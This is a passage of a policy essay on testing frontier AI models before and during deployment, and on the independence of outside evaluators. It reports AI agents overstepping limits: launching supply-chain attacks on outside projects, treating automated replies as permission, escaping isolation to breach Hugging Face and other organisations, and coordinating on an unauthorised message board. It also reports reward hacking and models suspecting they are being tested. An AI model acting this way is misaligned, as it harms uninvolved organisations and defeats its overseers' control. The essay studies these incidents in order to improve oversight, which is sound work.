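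AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Without them, Astra went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates may understate the problem, because some runs ended while the model was still trying to solve a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors.

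| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym | Simulated hacking challenges that the model had already failed to solve |
| Forbidden target | Two planted services in the test's own infrastructure | Outside software projects and the people who maintain them |
| Why attack it? | It contains a second prize | It offers a way to reach the assigned target |
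| GPT-5.6 Sol attacked | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| Astra attacked | None | 29.2% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, but both sets of results can be correct because a failure rate describes a model in a particular situation. Similarly, a driver who never runs a red light may still speed on an empty road, so watching the driver in only one of these situations would lead to the wrong conclusion.

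OpenAI had penalised Astra during training for cheating and for unauthorised actions. Taking a prize from the wrong place closely resembles cheating. An attack on outside software is also forbidden, but it helps the model complete its task, so Astra may not have connected it with that training. Its written reasoning is consistent with this explanation. The reasoning sometimes described the attack as permitted, and at other times as harmless, not explicitly prohibited, or the only option left. Sometimes Astra attacked even after deciding that the target was out of bounds.

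Astra also asked for permission, which neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 did. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing, it asked in 82% of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to go to the next step and use its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. An employee would not usually take an out-of-office reply as approval, but if a person had been available to refuse, many of these attacks might not have happened.

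When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the most serious attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the same ten scenarios. With only 49 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Developers can write better instructions, but they cannot expect every customer to do so, and Astra still attacked in some runs when the rule was explicit.

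Sol's lower rate may partly reflect weaker ability, since a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a model has to think of it first. Souly and colleagues also suspect that awareness of the simulation explains some of Astra's attacks. Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real and sometimes gave that doubt as a reason to attack. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

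In an earlier version of the test, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and published the 29.2% figure on 28 September. If Astra had attacked only because it detected that it was in a simulation, making the simulation more realistic should have reduced the attacks. The increase is some evidence against that explanation, though AISI may also have changed other parts of the test or what counted as an attack.

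AISI showed that a model with a perfect score on one test of restraint could badly fail a closely related one. But neither 29.2% nor zero is a forecast of what Astra does for ordinary customers. AISI chose situations likely to produce the behaviour it was testing for, and OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of it.

### Learning from earlier incidents

AISI knew what to look for because it had seen similar behaviour before. During a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two, both in one run. AISI stopped the related evaluations and later based the simulated test on the incident.

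The incident also allows a rough check on the simulation. Sol went out of bounds in one of the 35 real runs that involved it, or about 3%, compared with 6.3% in the simulation. The figures are fairly close, but one event is too few to confirm a rate, and AISI counted a wider range of actions in the real runs than in the simulated ones.

The best reply to the problem of coverage is to turn each incident into a test that the next model has to pass before release. OpenAI's honeypot test came about this way. AISI believes testers can greatly expand this method to find related failures. But somebody usually has to suffer the first incident. According to Help Net Security, AISI called detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

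Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had. The original Astra, which had been on the market for almost three months, succeeded in every run it completed, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Sol failed every time.

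Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons to treat the result with caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' defences because they did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach protected parts of the network more easily than AISI intended. The result therefore does not contradict the findings of Irregular, which had tested Astra against different targets and seen no successful attack on a fully hardened one.

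OpenAI's tests before release were broadly right, since the company had already put Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. But AISI's forecast was wrong, even though its staff had built the network and tested many earlier models. They now say that their results show the minimum these models can do, and that the models can probably do more.

### Would more time help?

More time would help least if testers used it only to repeat the tests they already have. In the hypothetical example, ten times as many tasks completed without a failure would lower the limit from about 67,000 failures a week to about 6,700. Lowering it to one would take 3.6 billion such tasks, and the developer would still have learned nothing about requests unlike those in the test. Repeating tests also would not stop a model from recognising them.

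Some tests need more days. Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a team with four business days could complete only a few runs one after another. It could run several at once, but would have little time to study the first results and design a better second round. AISI has also found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a hurried test may understate a model's ability.

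The history of AISI's own test is the strongest argument for more time. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its system card gave a figure of 12%, and AISI was still running further experiments. The figure of 29.2% came out 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for it, the company might still have released the model, because its safeguards are meant to stop such attacks, but it would have decided with better information.

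Much of the necessary work does not require access to the new model, however. AISI could use older models to build Zero Energy and improve its imitation of Claude Code. Evaluators therefore need time between models as well as time with each one. A pause or slower pacing would give them more time between models, as long as someone paid them to work during it. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. If she is right, testers will often spend a longer testing window using methods that do not work well.

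Several changes would make tests of any length more useful. Developers could report how many different situations and runs they tested, and the range of failure rates consistent with finding no failures. They could test each model with its safeguards on, to show what users will probably encounter, and with them off, to show what happens if the safeguards fail. They could also vary the instructions, which greatly affected the results in AISI's test. Testers also need to see a model's reasoning. Apollo could not see Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of an older model.

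The most direct improvement would be to check forecasts against what happens after release. OpenAI could publish how often it expects its monitor to flag a model in customers' work before releasing it, then publish the actual rate a few months later. It already runs such a monitor when customers use Astra with tools. It has made one small comparison of this kind, which found that models reason about grading and monitoring almost equally often in real and simulated coding sessions. Comparing predicted and actual rates of serious misconduct would be more useful, and after several releases regulators would have some basis for deciding how far to trust the next forecast.

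## Is release the right moment to test?

Even a perfect forecast of what a model will do after release can't prevent harm that happens before it. For weeks or months before the public can use a frontier model, its developer trains, stores and tests it, and often puts it to work. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR warned that during this time someone inside the company could misuse the model, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and thieves could steal its weights even if nobody was using it. METR agreed that testing before release prevents many harms, but it wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous ones sooner and protect the weights throughout.

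In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models they were testing had attacked real organisations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were working on the ExploitGym hacking evaluation, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they got around the controls that should have isolated them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

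Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack that breached an outside company. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

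OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring. California later sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim yet.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own past evaluations. On 30 July it announced that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests dating back to April. Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

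Unlike OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models did not have to defeat a barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside organisation's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away the signs that they had reached real systems. Anthropic also found that they were willing to do harm on the real internet to solve a test.

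Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. That may be why it reported breaches from the spring only at the end of July.

### Testing can cause harm

Hacking evaluations are unusually risky. Testers switch off a model's safeguards, give it a task that rewards persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and repeat the task thousands of times. If even one run in 10,000 ends in an attack on a real system, a developer that runs the test 20,000 times has about an 86% chance of causing at least one attack. More runs give a better estimate of how often the model misbehaves, but they also give it more opportunities to hurt someone.

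Better containment can make each run much safer. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the models offline by default and check the environment before each evaluation. Testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and monitor every run so they can stop it if the model exceeds its limits. They should also make sure the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task will often look for another way to finish it.

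Some of these precautions can make a test less informative. Anthropic wants every prompt to state what is in and out of scope, a step that sharply reduced Astra's attacks in the AI Security Institute's supply-chain test. But testers who always do this will learn less about how a model behaves for customers who don't. Simulating the internet, as the institute did, is a good compromise, despite the risk that a model recognises the test.

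A developer could meet a very strict standard for release and still cause incidents like these. That is awkward for people who think developers' own testing makes a pause unnecessary. They can fairly reply that both companies published what went wrong and improved their methods. But they had assumed that testing only reduces risk, and in these cases it created a risk for organisations that had no part in the tests.

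A halt in training would not have removed the hazard either, because developers could have kept testing the models they already had. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal would have allowed this.

Outside standards could also cover the tests, as aviation rules do, but they would have to apply to tests run by outsiders too. Anthropic's three breaches happened in an outside evaluator's environment, so moving tests from developers to independent bodies would not by itself make the tests safer.

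### Would OpenAI's public safeguards have prevented the attack?

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It based this on tests it ran after the incident. The claim is plausible. Those safeguards block many requests for help with hacking, and ExploitGym consists of such requests, so a fully protected model might have refused to start.

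But OpenAI could not have measured the agents' full hacking ability with those protections on. Its reply is reassuring about the product customers use, but it also supports the complaint that testing at release is too late, because the riskiest version of a model may be one that customers never see.

OpenAI has since moved more of its checks to earlier stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published in November, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape this isolation so that it can find the weak points first.

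In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also recommended requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like these to become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use, though it admits that AI models are hard to assess so rigorously. This is a considerable change from 2023, when OpenAI answered a call to halt training by describing the tests it ran before releasing models.

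Isolation can still fail. On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November announcement. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has built a system that can cut off the output of research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

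Another reason to test during training is that unwanted behavior is easier to undo then. In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview, still in training, was writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task. It went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behavior, losing three days of training. If it had found the problem just before release, it might have had to repeat far more of the work.

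Anthropic later trained another model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the same simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. Some of the danger in a hacking evaluation may therefore come from training tasks the developer chose months earlier, although Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of the summer's incidents.

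### Months of use inside the company

Once OpenAI's staff start working with a model, they can give it wider access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems, ITHome reports. OpenAI introduced its alignment check on Astra for this stage, but most laws and government reviews still focus on release.

A long time can pass between a model's first use inside a company and its public release. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, uses a chart from METR to compare the models available to Anthropic's staff with those available to the public. Most employees could use an early version of Mythos by late February. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, Anthropic held Mythos back from the public until June. The commentary adds that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

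Testing under the Trump administration's voluntary scheme starts no earlier than 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models at that point is reasonable in principle and objects mainly to the secrecy. But for a model on Mythos's schedule, officials would have started at least two months after most of the developer's staff did.

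Staff also use new models to build the next ones. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches notes that the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times and that METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Even at the low end, a model would start to affect the pace of AI development before anyone outside the company could use it.

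If each model helps to build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, development could become too fast for people to follow. Amodei does not think models can yet build their successors without people, but he thinks they may be able to soon.

Longer testing before release can make the problem worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless its developer also delays development and internal use. If a law added 20 business days of outside testing just before release, evaluators would have more time to examine the model, but its developer would also have another month as the only company able to use it.

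Brinton would let developers use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Outsiders could then see the models that developers were using. He expects the rule to cost developers little revenue, and he admits it would not slow them enough by itself. The rule would also give developers a reason to release models sooner. Some models are unsafe for the public mainly because criminals would misuse them, which is a weak reason to keep them from a developer's own researchers.

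### Four waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in its own research to improve future models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this period over time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

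annawang, writing on the forum LessWrong earlier that month, proposed a broader restriction that would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. She also cites a much longer delay that the AI Futures Project had suggested, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months ago could do AI research or help with it.

| Rule | Length | When the clock starts | What the developer may not do | What it may still do |
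|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | When training ends | Use the model in research to make future models more capable | Alignment, safety and security work |
| Amodei's proposed law | About 60 to 90 days; an agency could extend it | When training ends | Use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation | Other work |
| annawang's scheme | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | When the developer files a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor | Use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing | Safety testing, further training of the checkpoint, and approved emergency use |
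| AI Futures Project's suggestion | Nine months | When the developer trains the model | Use the model to do AI research or help with it | Work other than AI research |

Anthropic's trial is narrow. If the company's other rules allowed it, its staff could use a new model to write product code on the first day, which annawang's scheme would forbid.

The developer decides when training ends, and a rule that starts then may not cover checkpoints that staff use while training continues. annawang's rule would cover every checkpoint of a model that is capable enough, including those from the middle of training.

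If flagship models came out every ten weeks, roughly the interval between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, a 14-day wait would take up a fifth of the time between releases. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take up most or all of it, and under the nine-month rule researchers would be working with models three or four generations old.

### One model under annawang's scheme

The fingerprint, or hash, in annawang's scheme is a short code calculated from a checkpoint's exact weights. Any change to the weights changes the code. An auditor can therefore confirm that the model in use is the one the developer filed, without keeping a copy.

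Suppose a developer is training a model clearly more capable than its last one. The developer saves three checkpoints in March 2027 and files each fingerprint on the same day.

| Checkpoint | Developer files the fingerprint | Staff may start using it after a 10-day wait | Staff may start using it after a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 March | 11 March | 30 May |
| Second | 8 March | 18 March | 6 June |
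| Final | 15 March | 25 March | 13 June |

Safety testers can start on the first checkpoint on 1 March while the developer keeps training it, because annawang does not count further training as internal use. If the testers find a fault on 5 March, the developer can try to correct it in the second checkpoint, but that version has its own waiting period. With a 10-day waiting period, staff start using the first checkpoint before training ends. With a 90-day period, they can't use any version until 30 May, 11 weeks after training ends.

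The scheme has an exception for emergencies. If an older model started causing damage on 20 March and the final checkpoint could counter it, the auditor could let the developer use that checkpoint immediately, but only to deal with the incident. The body in charge of the rules would then confirm or withdraw the permission.

### Objections to waiting

annawang considers a stricter version of her own idea, in which a developer could not train the next checkpoint until the wait for the last one was over. She objects that each checkpoint would then stop the training run, so a developer in a hurry would have a reason to save as few as possible for testing. She also worries that these stops would create an overhang of better training methods.

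Her preferred version mostly avoids this problem, because filing a checkpoint does not delay training and lets staff use it sooner. But it may create the opposite problem, because a developer could file a fingerprint every day and test most of the checkpoints only briefly, so the auditor would also need to know what testing the developer did during each wait.

Waiting could also slow safety research, which often benefits from the most capable models. The loss from a 10-day wait is small, but a 90-day wait could be serious, especially under annawang's scheme. That scheme exempts safety testing but not safety research that uses the new model as an assistant. The AI Futures Project's rule, read literally, would keep new models out of safety research for nine months.

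Anthropic exempts this research, and Mynavi News reports that the company will use only models it has confirmed are safe to use internally. That condition matters because safety research is where a new model could most easily undermine its developer. The exemption also leaves a lot to interpretation. Fixing training tasks that reward cheating, for instance, is alignment work, but it may also make the next model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt and has not said that anyone will log which work uses the new model during the 14 days.

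A developer could also avoid a waiting period by releasing a series of small upgrades and claiming that none of them is new enough to count. annawang proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. Say that model scored 100 on some capability index and the rule applies to gains of at least 5 points. If the developer then released a version scoring 103, a later one scoring 106 would still have to wait, even though it gained only 3 points on the version before it.

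This is a clever solution, but it needs a good way to measure capability and a definition of "substantially more capable". The developer also makes the first judgement, and faces a penalty if that judgement turns out to be wrong. And since the fingerprint covers only a model's weights, new tools could make a model much more useful without starting another wait. Sam Altman made a similar objection to the proposed pause in 2023.

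A waiting period of this kind would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a safety evaluation. The September escape at OpenAI happened during training, which annawang also exempts. A longer wait might lead to more hazardous tests. Developers also need containment rules for training and testing, and those rules have to apply from the first checkpoint that could do serious harm.

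### A short pause that leaves time to test

A waiting period pauses one use of one model. Research continues with older models, and the developer can keep training new ones. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The slowing effect may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are longer than the waits but still short, because researchers would meanwhile use the best model already in service, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period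 would not delay ASI by that long.

Their exact figures deserve some scepticism because they depend on how much AI already speeds up research, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at one company ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. But the explanation for the small effect is convincing even if the figures are wrong, and it suggests that gaining an extra year would take either a much longer wait or some other limit alongside the wait.

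A waiting period may be more valuable as testing time. The AI Evaluator Forum says evaluations often need at least 20 business days. Fourteen days include only ten, though that is still more than twice what SecureBio had with Astra, and annawang's first 10 days could include as few as six. A 90-day wait would leave time for the 20 business days, a second round of tests and some repairs.

The wait is useful only if the developer gives testers the model at the start and acts on what they find. In both Anthropic's trial and annawang's preferred rule, the wait ends on a set date, although she notes that it could instead last until the developer meets some condition. If a fixed 14-day wait were the only rule, a developer whose testers found a serious fault on day 13 could still use the model to build its successor on day 15.

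## Can outside evaluators check the laboratories' findings?

A waiting period, like any other testing rule, does little good if outsiders cannot find out what the developer did during it. To check a laboratory's findings, evaluators need access to its models, records and staff, and enough time to follow up what they find. They also need the skill to interpret the evidence and the freedom to publish conclusions the laboratory dislikes. They must stay independent, which is hard if the laboratory pays them or can replace them with someone more agreeable.

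Companies and evaluators have argued most about access. Apollo Research maintains that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. For example, a company's monitors may not cover every place where staff use the model. An outsider who can only send prompts to the model will learn nothing about those procedures.

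### Testing before September 2026

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR, an outside evaluator, describing its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". The companies gave METR some non-public access and free use of their models.

OpenAI later put its terms into contracts, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from them. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. They also had to keep secret the contract's terms and whatever an unreleased model produced. OpenAI said it reviewed reports to protect confidential information and check facts. It approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, but readers could not tell whether it had refused others.

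METR obtained better terms for a study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR test its most capable internal model and see the model's raw reasoning. METR said the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but "had no editorial control". It also said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR, rather than the company alone, about the missing evidence.

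### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains how the company began to carry out its pledge. Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its models' safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can share.

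Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. But Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

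METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The first two exclusions would probably hinder METR little. The third could matter more, because a model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning appears as readable text, and many safety monitors depend on that text. METR can nevertheless study the text and check whether it matches what the model does.

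METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

SecureBio is on the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

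This arrangement fits badly with SecureBio's own rules. SecureBio says it publishes its own report or statement wherever public disclosure is appropriate, and that developers have no authority to conceal unfavourable results. If Anthropic refused to approve a critical review, SecureBio might have to break either its own rules or its agreement. The earlier review shows that Anthropic sometimes gives permission, but an evaluator most needs the right to publish when the company would prefer to refuse.

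The two arrangements therefore provide very different checks. METR has broad access, has reviewed Anthropic several times before, and has the right to publish unfavorable findings. SecureBio has the relevant expertise, but it sees only one part of the company's case and cannot publish on its own authority.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside AI models).

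| Assessor | What it will examine | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can withhold some information and decides which staff may talk freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI missed | The main assessment covers only that run |
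| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on models that only staff can use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the longest of those with an announced length. Its six people will test four claims over four months: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include questions it could not answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits essential to the agreement.

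Apollo quotes an unusual rule, which thezvi reproduces, about conversations with OpenAI staff. If, for example, an employee tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was not working for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this on the employee's word. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitor's records, or ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits the report's conclusions.

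The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and Apollo should not report rumours as findings. But asking for confirmation also reveals to OpenAI what its staff have been discussing, and may help it work out who was talking. Employees who are not on OpenAI's approved list have even less privacy, because if one approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

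Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms. From early December, Transluce's staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine selected alignment tests, many records from earlier training and testing, and safety documents. They can ask for more, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

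OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can check them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce otherwise controls what it writes, but it cannot publish anything about a model that only OpenAI's staff can use.

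That last restriction matters because such models may be the most dangerous ones OpenAI has. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, so someone outside the company's management will see them. The public will have to wait until OpenAI releases the model, if it ever does. Until then, a reader of the report could think that OpenAI's tests work well even if Transluce has found that they failed on the newest model.

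METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, and can look at checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and alarms from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that in October METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a wider study of OpenAI's monitoring.

### Employee-like access

None of this is what most people would take Altman's promise to mean. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. She thinks talking to employees is important because it reveals what an evaluator has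 overlooked.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. An assessor could confirm that OpenAI's alignment tests are well designed without learning whether managers ignored the results.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.) Different terms are not a serious fault in themselves, because a group studying alignment tests needs different records from one studying a training run. OpenAI's final say over so many of the terms matters more.

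OpenAI replied to NPR that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they would have "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims. This may be true for the questions OpenAI has agreed to, but an evaluator working like an employee could also investigate unplanned questions that arise from the evidence.

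ITPro reported that OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the accord. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, which went further.

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI, at least with METR, but Zvi thinks neither company has delivered everything it promised, because even a laboratory with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect. OpenAI's programme does have the advantage of using a wider range of methods. Goodfire's specialists may find signs of trouble inside a model that METR, which studies the model's behaviour, would miss.

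### Government institutes

Government testers do not need a laboratory's money, and a company cannot buy them. Britain's AI Security Institute has published unwelcome findings, such as its results on Astra's supply-chain attacks. For those tests, it could switch off some of OpenAI's safeguards and read the model's reasoning. It also has the skill to build its own simulated networks.

But neither the British institute ner its American counterpart, CAISI, can force a company to hand over a new model before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both institutes and several private evaluators as having tested its models. It added that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. This access is useful, but companies grant it voluntarily and can offer less next time.

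Political support for testing in the United States is also unreliable. In May 2026 President Trump abandoned an order for voluntary government reviews on the day he was due to sign it. CIO Dive reported that he said he did not want to hinder the country's lead over China. His administration then introduced a voluntary scheme in August. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI has renegotiated its agreements with the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, to allow tests before release.

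Making the tests compulsory would help, though perhaps less than it seems. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would then have too little time to do the tests it was legally entitled to do.

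The government institutes are often in the same position as private evaluators on access and time, as the British institute was with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their advantage is that a company that dislikes the results cannot choose a different government. But it can decline to cooperate, so an institute that wants to test the next model has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

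Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried that the findings might reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open, and METR's final terms are consistent with that. But METR is among the best-known evaluators and had an unusually strong position after both chief executives had made public promises. A smaller organization might have accepted the earlier terms.

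The companies also choose their reviewers. Under Anthropic's standard, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The standard still allows weaker conflicts of interest.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, is one example. Its AI business, Faculty, is to work with Anthropic on capability tests, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it could meet the standard. But it makes money when companies adopt Claude, and a damning report on Claude could reduce that income.

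METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not accepting payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it has enough money to risk offending a laboratory. It would find it harder to work without the laboratory's cooperation. If Anthropic withdrew its laptops and logins, METR could still pay its staff but would lose access to the evidence they study.

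METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* concludes that one section of the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access later that year. This is some evidence that METR does not have to flatter the laboratories it reviews, though one case does not prove that a laboratory will always tolerate criticism.

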